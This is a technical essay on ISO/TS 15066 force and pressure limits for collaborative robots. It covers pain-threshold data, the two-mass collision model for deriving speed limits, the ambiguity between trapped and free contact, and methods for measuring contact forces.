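A bolt head that touches 0.25 cm² of skin reaches the pressure limit of 190 N/cm² before the force limit of 140 N, so it may press with no more than 47.5 N (190 × 0.25). A flat 4 cm² pad would need 760 N to reach the same pressure, so the force limit applies first and the robot must stop at 140 N, when the pressure is only 35 N/cm².

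The crossover area ranges from 0.47 cm² at the pad of the dominant forefinger to 1.3 cm² at the shoulder joint. Under BGIA's limits for the hand, 135 N and 60 N/cm², the crossover area was 2.25 cm², and the same bolt head could press with only 15 N. The change to the Mainz values therefore made the most difference for small, hard objects, which may now press on the back of the hand about three times as hard.

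In practice, the load is hardly ever even, and the limit applies to the peak pressure. When the median volunteer felt pain at the back of the non-dominant hand, the force was 44 N, an average of 23 N/cm² under the plunger. The median peak pressure was 141 N/cm², about six times as high. For a contact with the same ratio of peak to average, the pressure limit would be reached before the force limit on any area up to about 4.5 cm², instead of 0.74 cm². An integrator who divides the force by the area of the gripper's face could therefore approve a contact that is well over the pressure limit.

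The ratio also depends on what is under the skin. Geissler and colleagues found more prominent pressure peaks over bone, while over muscle the pressure was higher around the plunger's corners. Rounding a tool's edges helps in both cases. Some firms had done this by October 2014, after hearing the interim results from Mainz and before ISO had published any of the limits.

A larger contact area may not let people tolerate more force. Lucas and colleagues pressed three square plungers, 7, 14 and 24 mm wide, against six points on the arms and hands of 11 men. At all six points, the middle plunger needed the greatest force to cause pain. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 N with the smallest plunger, 64 N with the middle one and 32 N with the largest. The researchers suspect, but have not shown, that the load shifts from the skin to deeper tissue as the plunger gets larger.

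The sample was small, with only eleven men. If the result holds up, though, the Mainz team happened to use a plunger size at which people tolerate unusually high forces, since its plunger had the same dimensions as the middle one in this study.

### Doubling the limits for a brief impact

The Mainz team tested only slow pressing, so its data don't show how much people can tolerate when a contact lasts a fraction of a second. To cover these brief contacts, the table doubles both limits everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face. A robot may therefore strike the back of the non-dominant hand with up to 280 N and 380 N/cm² if the hand is free to recoil.

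DGUV derived the factor from two papers, one by Yamada and colleagues (1997) on pain tolerance in people who share a space with robots, and one by Mewes and Mauser (2003) on limiting forces at crushing points. DGUV regards a factor of two as conservative because, by its reading, the literature supports at least two and usually more.

BGIA had been more cautious. Its force limits for impacts were only 1.0 to 1.5 times its force limits for clamping, and its pressure limits were the same for both. It allowed impacts of 180 N on the hand and 250 N on the thigh, compared with 280 N and 440 N in the table. The clamping limit for the thigh was 220 N in both.

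The factor of two has weaker support than the pressure limits. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) distinguishes between values in the table that volunteer tests have verified and unverified values from the literature. Their group at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg had searched more than 800 sources for suitable studies of impacts on volunteers and found too few to derive limits from. In the group's own preliminary tests, painful impact pressures ranged from 0.4 to 4 times the Mainz clamping values, depending on the body point. A single factor for nearly the whole body can therefore only be a rough compromise.

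DGUV's notes don't explain why the factor of two doesn't apply to the skull, forehead and face, but its design rules suggest a reason. Under those rules, an installation's layout should keep the robot away from people's heads, even during foreseeable misuse. If the factor did apply, a 260 N blow to the forehead would count as acceptable.

Behrens and Elkmann take ISO/TS 15066 to prohibit impacts to the neck as well, but the table allows them up to 300 N because it gives the neck a factor of two. The only measuring points in this region are on the neck muscle and the lowest neck vertebra. The throat has no limit of its own, and DGUV rules out any contact with the larynx.

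If an integrator can't rule out contact with the head, DGUV requires them to minimize it and measure the force and pressure. For a brief blow to the forehead, the only limits to compare these measurements with are the clamping limits of 130 N and 130 N/cm².

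## Converting a force limit into a speed limit

A robot program specifies where the arm should go and how fast, but it can't directly specify the force of a collision, which depends on what the arm hits. An integrator who finds a limit of 280 N for a brief blow to the hand therefore has to work out which speed would produce that force. ISO/TS 15066 includes a simple collision model for this calculation, and the integrator can enter the resulting speed in the robot's safety controller. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, lists speed-limit monitoring among the safety functions.

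### Two masses and a spring

The model treats the robot and the body part as two blocks on a straight track, with a spring between them that represents the person's soft tissue. Each block has an effective mass, which is the share of the robot's or the person's mass that takes part in the impact. If a robot bumps your hand, for example, the mass of your legs hardly affects the impact.

The calculation uses these quantities:

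- mᵣ is the effective mass of the robot, in kilograms.
- mₕ is the effective mass of the body part, in kilograms.
- v is the speed at which the two approach each other, in metres per second.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, meaning the force needed to compress it by a given distance, in newtons per metre.
- F is the greatest force during the contact, in newtons.

The speed limit follows in five steps:

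1. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest, so the total momentum is mᵣv.
2. The contact squeezes the tissue, which slows the robot and pushes the body part forward until both move at the same speed, w. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed. Momentum has stayed the same, so mᵣv = (mᵣ + mₕ)w.
3. The kinetic energy has fallen from ½mᵣv² to ½(mᵣ + mₕ)w². Substituting w from step 2 gives a difference of ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ. Physicists call μ the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.
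4. The missing energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k).
5. Setting the two energies equal gives F²/(2k) = ½μv², and therefore **v = F / √(μk)**.

The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so doubling the limit for a brief contact also doubles the speed. Any error in that factor of two causes the same percentage error in the speed. Stiffness has a weaker effect, since the permitted speed is only halved for a body part that is four times as stiff.

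Researchers disagree about whether ISO's formula is too conservative in assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call this assumption highly conservative because most real collisions involve some rebound. Riccardo Zanella and two colleagues at the University of Twente argue in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that rebound makes no difference because the force peaks before any rebound begins. The derivation supports the Twente team, since none of its five steps depends on what happens after the greatest compression.

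Other simplifications matter more. Tissue isn't an ideal spring, and the robot's motors may keep pushing during the impact. Forces measured in real collisions sometimes don't match the model's predictions.

### A blow to the hand

The Twente team based its calculations on the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. With no tool attached, its effective mass under the ISO method is about 5.54 kg. ISO gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m).

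The reduced mass is 0.6 × 5.54 / (0.6 + 5.54), or about 0.541 kg, and √(0.541 × 75,000) is about 201. If the hand is free to recoil, the limit is 280 N and the permitted speed is 280 / 201 = 1.39 m/s, about walking pace.

At this speed the arm carries about 5.4 joules of kinetic energy, but only about a tenth of it goes into compressing the hand. Most of the rest remains as motion, because the robot pushes the hand along. In the model the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds, which leaves the robot almost no time to brake, so the force of the initial impact depends mainly on the speed before contact.

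If the hand is resting against a steel fixture, it can't move away, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite. The term 1/mₕ becomes zero, and the reduced mass rises from 0.541 kg to the robot's full 5.54 kg. Even with the 280 N limit, the permitted speed would be only 0.43 m/s. The force limit for a trapped hand is also lower, at 140 N, which halves the permitted speed to 0.22 m/s, less than a sixth of the speed for a free hand.

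This is slower than 0.25 m/s, ISO's benchmark for slow movement. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), of the Italian accident insurer INAIL, explain that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 creates a Class I for robots with at most 10 kg of moving mass, a top speed of 0.25 m/s and a maximum force of 50 N. These robots may have less reliable safety functions than others. The researchers suggest that the Class I limits could be enough to keep contacts below the applicable thresholds.

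In the collision model, a robot with 10 kg of moving mass and no payload has an effective mass of 5 kg, and at 0.25 m/s it would hit a trapped hand with about 153 N. The 50 N condition rules this out only if the manufacturer's test measures the initial impact as well as the steady push that follows. Ferraro and her colleagues point out that the standard doesn't clearly define the clamping force that manufacturers have to measure.

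### Halving the force is not enough when the hand is trapped

The formula describes a 0.6 kg hand that moves out of the way, so it gives too high a speed for clamping, even with the lower force limit entered. For the hand, that limit gives 140 / 201, or about 0.69 m/s. If the robot traps the hand at that speed, the same model predicts a force of about 450 N, more than three times the limit.

The Twente team's main criticism of the ISO method concerns trapped body parts. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes trapped from free body parts in its definitions and force limits, but according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, its collision model uses the same masses for both. The team recommends treating a trapped body part as immovable and warns that the ISO method may otherwise understate the risk.

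The error is larger when the body part's effective mass is small compared with the robot's mass, so it is largest for the hands, neck and arms. With a 5.54 kg robot, the formula allows 3.2 times the speed it should for a trapped hand, about 2.4 times for a trapped neck and about 1.9 times for a trapped forearm. For the chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kg, the allowed speed is only about 7% too high, because the chest hardly moves during the impact even when it isn't trapped.

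The criticism applies to the calculated speeds, not to the force limits. An integrator who measures the force with an instrument fixed in place of the hand would find that it exceeds the limit. The Twente correction is also incomplete, since it covers the energy the robot brings into the collision but not the continued push of its motors. Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022), engineers at the robot manufacturer ABB, tried to fill this gap in *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*. Their model makes the permissible speed depend on how sensitively the robot detects a collision, and they checked it against collision measurements on an ABB arm.

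### The body's mass and stiffness

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO values for all 12 body regions. The last two columns of this table apply the formula to the 5.54 kg robot, using the force limit for brief contact if the body part is free. If it is trapped, the calculation uses the lower limit and treats the body part as immovable.

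| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed if free (m/s) | Speed if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Neck | 50 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 40 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Hand and fingers | 75 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Thigh and knee | 50 | 75 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
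| Lower leg | 60 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

A body region with a higher force limit doesn't always allow a higher speed. The thigh's limit is twice that of the abdomen, 220 N against 110 N, yet the robot may approach the abdomen faster. The abdomen is five times as soft, so at the same speed it stops the robot more gradually and with less force.

The effective mass of a body part can differ from its weight. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg in a man of average build, but *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* explains that ISO uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh, ISO replaces an anatomical mass of about 9.8 kg with 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, on the grounds that a standing person's leg can't recoil from an impact. The larger mass lowers the permitted speed from about 1.05 to 0.87 m/s.

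The 75 kg mass fits awkwardly with the doubled limits. ISO doubles the thigh's limits for transient contact, which it defines as contact in which the body part can recoil, but it sets the thigh's mass as if the thigh couldn't. The combination makes sense if people tolerate more force because the blow is short, whether or not the leg moves away, but ISO's definition depends on recoil, not duration.

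The masses probably come from a 1988 report on the body mass of male military aviators, which is listed in the ISO/TS 15066 bibliography reproduced by Certifico. In this model, using men's masses errs on the safe side, because a lighter hand gives way more easily and so receives less force at the same speed. Reducing the hand's effective mass from 0.6 kg to 0.4 kg would raise the permitted speed from 1.39 to 1.67 m/s. The model doesn't account for the possibility that a person with smaller hands also feels pain at a lower force.

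Stiffness is harder to determine, since it changes as tissue compresses and a finger pad is softer than a knuckle. In a draft guideline on converting measured forces, DGUV (2022) notes that the stiffnesses found for body regions sometimes differ from those of the springs in measuring devices. Force varies with the square root of stiffness, which reduces the effect of such errors. If the hand is 20% stiffer than assumed, the force rises by about 10%. Padding on the robot lowers the force. A cover as soft as the hand would halve the combined stiffness and allow about 40% more speed.

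These speeds account only for the force limit. If a bolt head touches just 0.25 cm² of the back of the hand, the pressure limit for a brief impact allows 95 N instead of 280 N. With the same stiffness, the permitted speed drops from 1.39 to 0.47 m/s.

The Twente team's advice on larger contacts is unsafe, however, because the force limits apply whatever the contact area. The team assumes that the limits refer to a contact area of at most 1 cm² and concludes that the robot could go twice as fast if the area were 2 cm². At that speed, the robot could stay within the pressure limit while hitting the hand with twice the permitted force.

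### How heavy is the robot?

ISO calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full payload, including the tool. The Panda's moving parts weigh about 11.1 kg, which gives the 5.54 kg used above. This simplified formula requires only a data sheet, but it gives the same result for every arm position and impact direction.

In reality, both matter. If someone pushes sideways against your hand while your elbow is bent, little more than your forearm moves. If they push along your straight arm towards the shoulder, they have to move much of your body. A more exact formula for a robot takes this into account:

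1/mᵣ = uᵀ J(q) M(q)⁻¹ J(q)ᵀ u

Here q is the set of joint angles and u is the direction of the impact. M(q) is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard it is to accelerate the joints in that position. J(q) is the Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The superscript T marks a transpose. The formula gives the mass that someone would feel when pushing the arm at that point in that direction.

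The shortcut usually gives a higher mass than this formula, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. But it can give too low a mass, and so allow too high a speed, for example when a nearly straight arm hits something along its own length. If the true effective mass were 10 kg instead of 5.54 kg, the force at the speed calculated for a trapped hand would be 188 N instead of 140 N. For a free hand, the force would rise only from 280 N to 286 N, because the hand's small mass limits it. An accurate estimate of the robot's mass therefore matters most when the body part is heavy or trapped.

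Benzi and colleagues point out that the exact formula requires precise knowledge of the inertia matrix, which integrators don't always have. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi took a different approach and designed a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which allowed higher speeds in their simulations. It is doubtful whether a real controller could respond in time to a blow that peaks after a few thousandths of a second.

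### What the cautious assumptions cost

The Twente team calculated how much slower a robot must move when its integrator relies on simple, cautious assumptions. It simulated the Panda with no tool or payload and its flange pointing down, placed it at points on a 5 cm grid, and calculated its effective mass in 20 directions at each point. It then averaged the permitted speeds for each body region, assuming brief contact with a body part that was free to recoil.

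The average speed was 0.217 m/s for the face, 0.283 m/s for the skull and forehead, 0.828 m/s for the lower leg and 2.209 m/s for the hand. For the other eight body regions, it was between 1.5 and 1.8 m/s. These speeds correspond to an effective mass of roughly 1.7 kg, less than a third of what the ISO shortcut gives. Using the shortcut reduced the speed by 10% for the hand, 30% for the face and 44% for the thigh.

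The figure for the hand appears to be too high. A 10% reduction from 2.209 m/s gives 1.99 m/s, but the formula gives 1.39 m/s with the same robot mass and the 280 N limit. The limit for brief contact would have to be about 400 N, or twice 200 N, to give 1.99 m/s. The team may have got 200 N by multiplying a pressure limit of 200 N/cm² by 1 cm². With the 280 N limit, the hand's average would be about 1.55 m/s, similar to most of the other regions. The forehead and chest figures are also off by up to a tenth, while the remaining nine agree with the ISO force limits.

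These averages show what a system could gain by tracking the person and adjusting the speed continuously. None of them would be a safe speed setting for the whole workspace, since the arm is effectively heavier in some positions and directions than in others.

Many installations can't do this, so their integrators may have to assume the worst case, in which any contact could trap a person's face. With the ISO shortcut, that assumption limits the Panda to about 0.10 m/s everywhere. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* concludes that a robot could move more than ten times as fast if it could detect that it was about to touch a less sensitive body region that was free to recoil.

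The average speed limit for contact with the forearm falls from 1.69 m/s to 1.32 m/s with the ISO shortcut for the robot's mass. Assuming that the forearm is trapped reduces the limit to 0.34 m/s, and assuming that the robot could hit a face instead reduces it to 0.10 m/s. The total reduction is almost seventeenfold, but the mass shortcut accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. Most of the reduction comes from not knowing which part of the body the robot will hit and whether that part can move away.

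If an integrator can arrange the workplace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head, the face limit no longer sets the speed. For the Panda, removing a fixture that could trap a hand would raise the permitted speed from 0.22 to 1.39 m/s. The tenfold gain therefore comes from comparing the most cautious installation with an ideal one, and many real installations could get part of it without tracking people by camera or any other means.

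Some controllers limit the robot's energy instead of its speed. In simulation, Benzi and colleagues tested one that gives the robot a limited supply of energy, set by the nearest body part, so that its kinetic energy can't exceed what that part may absorb. The controller treats every body part as trapped, and for the Panda and a free hand it allows only about a tenth of the kinetic energy that the ISO formula permits.

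## Deciding which limit applies to a contact

Before looking up a contact limit, an integrator has to decide which part of the body the robot may hit and whether that part can move away (transient contact) or not (quasi-static contact). ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, explicitly requires the integrator to consider both. The integrator also has to decide whether the surface is blunt enough for the limits to apply. All three decisions come before any measurement, and a mistake in one of them can matter far more than a measurement error of a few newtons.

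### The body part and the surface

The integrator has to predict how people will move to identify which body part the robot could touch. ISO asks the integrator to consider contacts that are intended or "reasonably foreseeable", and mentions fatigue, lapses of concentration, reflexes, misuse and people working underneath the robot.

Suppose a robot sets parts down on a bench. Workers reach in with their hands, so the clamping limit is 140 N. If a worker bends down to pick up a dropped screw, their face comes level with the gripper, and the limit for the face is 65 N. The integrator has to use the lower limit if that movement is reasonably foreseeable, which is a matter of judgment even though the limits are numeric. ISO recommends that the user of the robot take part in the risk assessment, which helps because the people on the line know how often screws fall.

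The surface matters because the limits apply only to blunt contact. According to Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, the technical specification tells integrators to always avoid sharp contacts and contacts in a near-singular configuration, such as an arm stretched almost straight, where a small motor torque can produce a very large force. As of December 2024, no ISO document gave force limits for sharp contacts, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

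Some surfaces, such as a knife blade, are clearly not blunt. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether an application is acceptable if the robot is too weak to hurt anyone but is handling a knife. The edge of a stamped steel bracket and the pins on a circuit board are harder to classify. Matthias Umbreit, writing for IBF Solutions, considers the pressure limits particularly important for sharp-edged workpieces and tools, so he apparently thinks they cover some edges.

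The pressure limit alone is not enough to assess contact with a sharp edge, because it comes from tests with a rounded plunger, which give little information about when an edge starts to cut. A pressure sensor also averages the load over each of its cells. If a blade 0.05 mm wide crosses a cell 1 mm wide, the sensor registers about a twentieth of the true pressure.

A smooth, padded robot arm can press a hand against the corner of a fixture, so the sharpest surface in a contact may not be on the robot. The final draft of ISO/PAS 5672, a 2023 specification for measuring contact forces, therefore advises testers to find out whether the surface with the tightest curve is on the robot or on the obstacle behind the person.

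### Two definitions of a trapped hand

The choice between quasi-static and transient contact decides whether the limit for a hand is 140 N or 280 N.

ISO/TS 15066 defines two types of contact. In a quasi-static contact, the body part "can be clamped" between a moving part of the robot and something else. In a transient contact, it is "not clamped and can recoil or retract". These definitions overlap slightly. If the robot touches your hand a few centimetres above a fixture, your hand isn't clamped yet, but it could be.

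The larger problem comes 14 pages later. As Kirschner and colleagues show, ISO describes the two types again there and adds a second criterion, the length of the load. A quasi-static contact now traps the body part and also presses on it for an extended time. A transient contact leaves the body part free to recoil and is also short. That leaves two combinations without a category:

| | Short load | Long load |
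|---|---|---|
| Body part can recoil | Transient | Neither |
| Body part can't recoil | Neither | Quasi-static |

The bottom left cell matters most because many robots for collaborative applications are built to back away when they detect a collision, which produces this kind of contact. Suppose a robot pins a worker's hand against a steel fixture and retreats after a fifth of a second. Under the first definition, the contact is quasi-static because the hand couldn't recoil. Under the second, it is neither quasi-static, because the load was short, nor transient, because the hand was trapped.

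Other publications fill the gap with different criteria. Some use a time limit. A 2017 white paper from the TÜV Austria Group, quoted by Kirschner and colleagues, counts a contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* also describes transient contacts as lasting less than 0.5 seconds. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, from the Belgian technology centre Sirris, uses freedom of movement and distinguishes clamping from collisions, which the person can readily move away from. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a study of padded robot covers, counts an impact on a constrained body part as transient unless the robot then clamps that body part.

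*Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)*, a test protocol for integrators from the EU-funded robot safety project COVR, includes both criteria in one glossary entry. The entry repeats ISO's definition of transient contact, in which the body part isn't clamped, and then adds that the transient phase is the first 500 milliseconds of the force signal. That phase can occur in any contact, including one where the body part is clamped. Measuring devices use the time criterion. They compare the early part of the signal with the transient limit and the rest with the quasi-static limit, whether or not the body part could have moved.

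### Five readings of the same contact

Kirschner and colleagues worked out what an integrator could do with a robot that pins a body part and retreats at once. They found five defensible procedures, which they call A, B1, B2, C and D. For the hand, they work like this:

| Reading | Force limit | How the integrator finds the force | Mass of the hand | Mass of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 N | Collision formula | 0.6 kg | ISO shortcut |
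| B1 | 280 N | Collision formula | Immovable | ISO shortcut |
| B2 | 280 N | Collision formula | Immovable | Exact formula |
| C | 140 N | Measurement | – | – |
| D | 280 N | Measurement | – | – |

Readings A, B1 and B2 classify the contact as transient because it is short. An integrator can then calculate a speed with the collision formula from ISO/TS 15066. Reading A takes every value from the document, including those that assume the hand can move out of the way, although the hand in this case can't. B1 makes the correction that the Twente team recommends, and B2 also uses the exact formula for the robot's mass.

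Under readings C and D, the contact is quasi-static because the hand is trapped. Kirschner and colleagues found no formula in ISO/TS 15066 for this case, so the integrator has to measure the force. The integrator then compares the result with the quasi-static limit under C, or with the transient limit under D because the contact was short.

For the Franka Emika arm used in the speed calculations above, the paper lists 1.29 m/s under reading A, 0.55 m/s under B2 and 0.40 m/s under B1. It doesn't calculate speeds for C and D, but force is roughly proportional to speed, so C should allow about half the speed that D does. If the formula is roughly right, C would allow about 0.2 m/s. Two careful integrators could therefore set the same arm to speeds that differ by a factor of about six, and both could cite ISO/TS 15066.

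Kirschner and colleagues think reading C slows the robot unnecessarily. Whether they are right depends on why the limits double for a short contact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* says the limits double because human tissue tolerates short loads better. If so, the duration should decide which limit applies, and the lack of room to recoil should matter only because it increases the force. This is reading D, which I find the most sensible of the five. But the sources offer little support for the doubling, and an integrator who chooses D also relies on the robot to release the hand soon enough for the higher limit to apply. If the arm fails to detect the hand and stays where it is, the contact becomes a lasting clamp and the limit drops to 140 N.

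### What the robots did

The team then tested the three readings that use the formula. They used four commercial arms: a Universal Robots UR10e, a Franka Emika, a KUKA LBR iiwa 14 and a Techman TM5-700. Each arm drove its flange into a fixed measuring device that imitated either a hand or a back, at a central position in the robot's working area and again at an outer position 100 to 200 mm further away.

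They didn't test reading A for the hand because the device could take at most 500 N and they expected the speeds of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s to exceed that. The "over 500 N" entries in their results are therefore predictions. They are plausible, since the collision formula with an immovable hand gives about 830 N for the Franka arm at its listed speed and about 1,130 N for the UR10e.

Reading B1 produced these forces, in newtons:

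| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Hand, central | Hand, outer | Back, central | Back, outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 | 257 | 296 |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 | 191 | 147 |
| KUKA iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 | 289 | 237 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 | 311 | 246 |

The speeds were supposed to keep the force on the hand at or below 280 N. At the central position, all four robots exceeded that limit, by 9 to 147 N. At the outer position, three stayed within it and the Techman arm was slightly over. The formula gives speeds of 0.30 to 0.43 m/s for these arms, slightly higher than the listed ones. At the listed speeds, it predicts only about 255 N, so its error was larger than a comparison with 280 N suggests.

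The Techman result is especially hard to reconcile with the formula. The team had no figure for the mass of that arm's moving parts, so they used the mass of the whole robot, which should have made the prediction too high. Instead, the prediction was the largest underestimate of the four. The force also fell from 427 N to 292 N when the point of contact moved outwards, although ISO's shortcut for the robot's mass does not depend on position.

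A better estimate of the mass made the results worse. Under reading B2, which the team could try only on the Franka arm, the calculated mass dropped from 5.54 kg to 2.9 kg and the listed speed rose to 0.55 m/s. The force on the hand was then 413 N at the central position and 347 N at the outer one. The excess mass in ISO's shortcut had apparently provided a safety margin for factors the formula leaves out. Kirschner and colleagues suggest these may be how sensitively the robot detects a contact and how far it travels while braking, both of which a realistic model would need to include. They conclude that nobody should use the formula to estimate the force of such a contact on the hand.

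For the back, the team concluded the opposite, that the formula strongly overestimates the force and slows robots down needlessly. The transient limit there is 420 N, and every force measured under B1 and B2 was well below it. Reading A gave mixed results, with 444 N for the KUKA arm at 0.55 m/s and 443 N for the Techman arm at 0.46 m/s, both at the central position.

The listed speeds cast doubt on this conclusion. Under B1 they are the same for the back as for the hand, although the back is softer and has a higher limit. With the paper's back stiffness of 35 N/mm, the formula would allow 0.67 to 0.95 m/s. At the listed speeds, it predicts a force of about 175 N, not 420 N, and seven of the eight measured forces were higher than that. If the robots really ran at those speeds, the formula underestimated the force on the back as well, and the readings were low only because the robots were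 moving slowly.

The measurements on the hand don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that the choice of reading has physical consequences. But the sample is small, with one arm of each type and two positions. Sami Haddadin, a co-author, disclosed that he held shares in Franka Emika, whose arm came closest to the limit at the central position.

### New words for old categories

Kirschner and colleagues propose mostly a change in terminology, so that ISO no longer uses "transient" and "quasi-static" for two different distinctions. "Constrained" and "unconstrained" would describe whether the body part can recoil, and "dynamic" and "quasi-static" would describe the phase of the force. The pinned hand would then be unambiguously classed as a constrained contact in the dynamic phase.

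They also offer a decision tree and what they call collision force maps. A map records the forces that a particular robot produced at various speeds and positions, so that an integrator can begin testing near the right speed instead of trusting the formula. The maps help predict the force of a contact, but the user still has to know which limit applies to it. In their own example, a hand trapped in a dynamic contact, they use 280 N. A new name for the contact doesn't determine its limit, which ISO would have to assign.

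ISO had already circulated a draft of the new ISO 10218-2, dated December 2020, when Kirschner and colleagues wrote their paper. The draft moved the first pair of definitions into notes and added information on how to measure contact forces. Kirschner and colleagues called these changes a step forward but said the draft still didn't distinguish the contact scenarios adequately.

The closest thing to a reply from ISO is the measurement specification of 2023. In its final draft, ISO classifies contacts by two independent characteristics, which are almost exactly the ones the team had proposed. This gives four types:

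- Push: the body part is free to move and the force builds up slowly.
- Pinch: the body part is constrained and the force builds up slowly.
- Impact: the body part is free to move and the force rises and falls quickly.
- Crush: the body part is constrained and the force rises quickly, then stays constant once the robot has stopped.

The paper may not have prompted this, since similar terms were already in use in robotics. The scheme also covers the other empty cell in the earlier table. A long push against someone who can step away normally needs no test, and if the risk assessment calls for one, the tester treats the push as a pinch. The retreating robot is harder to classify, because its contact is dynamic and constrained, like a crush, but its force doesn't stay constant, which the description of a crush requires. ISO kept a clause on contact types in the published version.

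Two years later, ISO went back to the old terms. The annex with the limits in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 is called "Limits for quasi-static and transient contact". Umbreit, who sits on the committee responsible for it, distinguishes the two types only by whether clamping occurs and doesn't mention duration.

By this definition, the limit for the pinned hand is 140 N, however quickly the robot retreats. But according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO kept the methods for both types of contact unchanged from ISO/TS 15066, and the Twente team understands those methods to include the half-second boundary. The revision therefore probably didn't resolve the conflict, and two integrators can still arrive at different limits for the same hand, 140 N if they rely on the definition and 280 N if they rely on the duration. For machinery in general, a separate ISO draft report, *Safety of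 machinery* (2025), sorts contacts into five groups rather than two.

### An exact number and an ordinary word

The conflict between the definitions is a drafting error that a committee could easily fix by stating which limit applies to a short contact with a trapped body part. Even then, "trapped" would have an open texture, in Hart's sense, with borderline cases such as a hip against a trolley whose brake may or may not be on.

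ISO can replace the word with another number. In the draft of the measurement specification, a contact counts as unconstrained only if there are at least 500 mm of free space to the next fixed object. An inspector can check that with a tape measure, but someone still has to decide whether the trolley is a fixed object. The distance is reasonable for the whole body, but a hand needs much less room, so ISO refers readers to ISO 13854 for more precise distances, such as 100 mm for a hand and 25 mm for a finger. To pick the right one, the integrator has to make the first of the three decisions, which body part will be in the gap.

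The half-second boundary works similarly. It is easy to apply to a recorded signal, but a small difference in duration can change whether a contact passes. A robot that presses on a trapped hand with 200 N passes if it lets go after 0.45 seconds and fails if it lets go after 0.55 seconds, although the person would hardly feel the difference. Numeric rules usually have sharp cutoffs like this, and this rule has one for the force and another for the contact category.

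An integrator can avoid most of these arguments by applying the quasi-static limit to every contact near a fixture, but this roughly halves the permitted speed there compared with reading D. Moving the fixture away from the robot's path slows the robot less and removes the need to decide whether the hand was trapped.

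## Measuring whether an installation meets the limits

Once an integrator knows which limit applies, someone has to measure how hard the robot hits or presses. The usual method is to let the robot run into a device that stands in for the body. The device has a plate mounted on a spring, a rubber pad on the front of the plate, and a load cell behind the spring that records the force.

ISO/TS 15066 gives limits but doesn't describe how to measure against them. Several organisations filled this gap in stages:

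- DGUV specified springs, pads and signal filters in its 2017 guidance sheet.
- The Robotic Industries Association, an American trade body, added advice on calibrating devices, on how many tests to run and on when to repeat them. It published this as RIA's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018).
- The COVR project wrote step-by-step protocols with forms to fill in, such as COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021).
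- ISO based Annex N of ISO 10218-2 on the RIA report, which brought a test method into a full ISO standard, although only as guidance.
- ISO/PAS 5672 (2023) expands a draft of Annex N. In it, ISO covers the design and calibration of devices, gives methods for free impacts and works through two example installations.

ISO/PAS 5672 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that lasts six years at most, according to Sirris. ISO therefore has until late 2029 to turn it into an international standard, make it part of one, or withdraw it.

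### Running the test

The COVR protocol for trapped body parts and the DGUV sheet together give this sequence:

1. Take the contact points from the risk assessment, along with the body part at risk at each one.
2. Mount the device on a rigid support, at a right angle to the robot's movement. COVR wants the support to be at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring. With a 150 N/mm spring, it would then give way by no more than 0.1 mm under 300 N.
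3. Fit the spring and pad for the body part.
4. Warm the robot up for an hour, then load the final program with the real tool and workpiece. Switch off every function that limits force or speed but isn't rated for safety, because it could fail unnoticed. If that is impossible, assume the greatest force and speed the robot can reach.
5. Start the robot far enough back for it to reach its programmed speed, and let it hit the device. Do this three times.
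6. Filter the force signal and subtract any reading the device showed before contact.
7. Read the highest force in the first half second and the highest force after that. Compare the first with the limit for brief contact and the second with the limit for lasting contact.

DGUV's springs and pads are meant to imitate 12 body regions. Shore A is a scale of rubber hardness, on which a car tyre measures roughly 70.

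| Pad | Body region and spring stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|
| 7 mm thick, Shore A 70 | Skull and forehead 150; face 75; hand and fingers 75; neck 50; lower arm and wrist 40; chest 25; pelvis 25 |
| 14 mm thick, Shore A 30 | Lower leg 60; thigh and knee 50; back and shoulders 35; upper arm and elbow 30 |
| 21 mm thick, Shore A 10 | Abdomen 10 |

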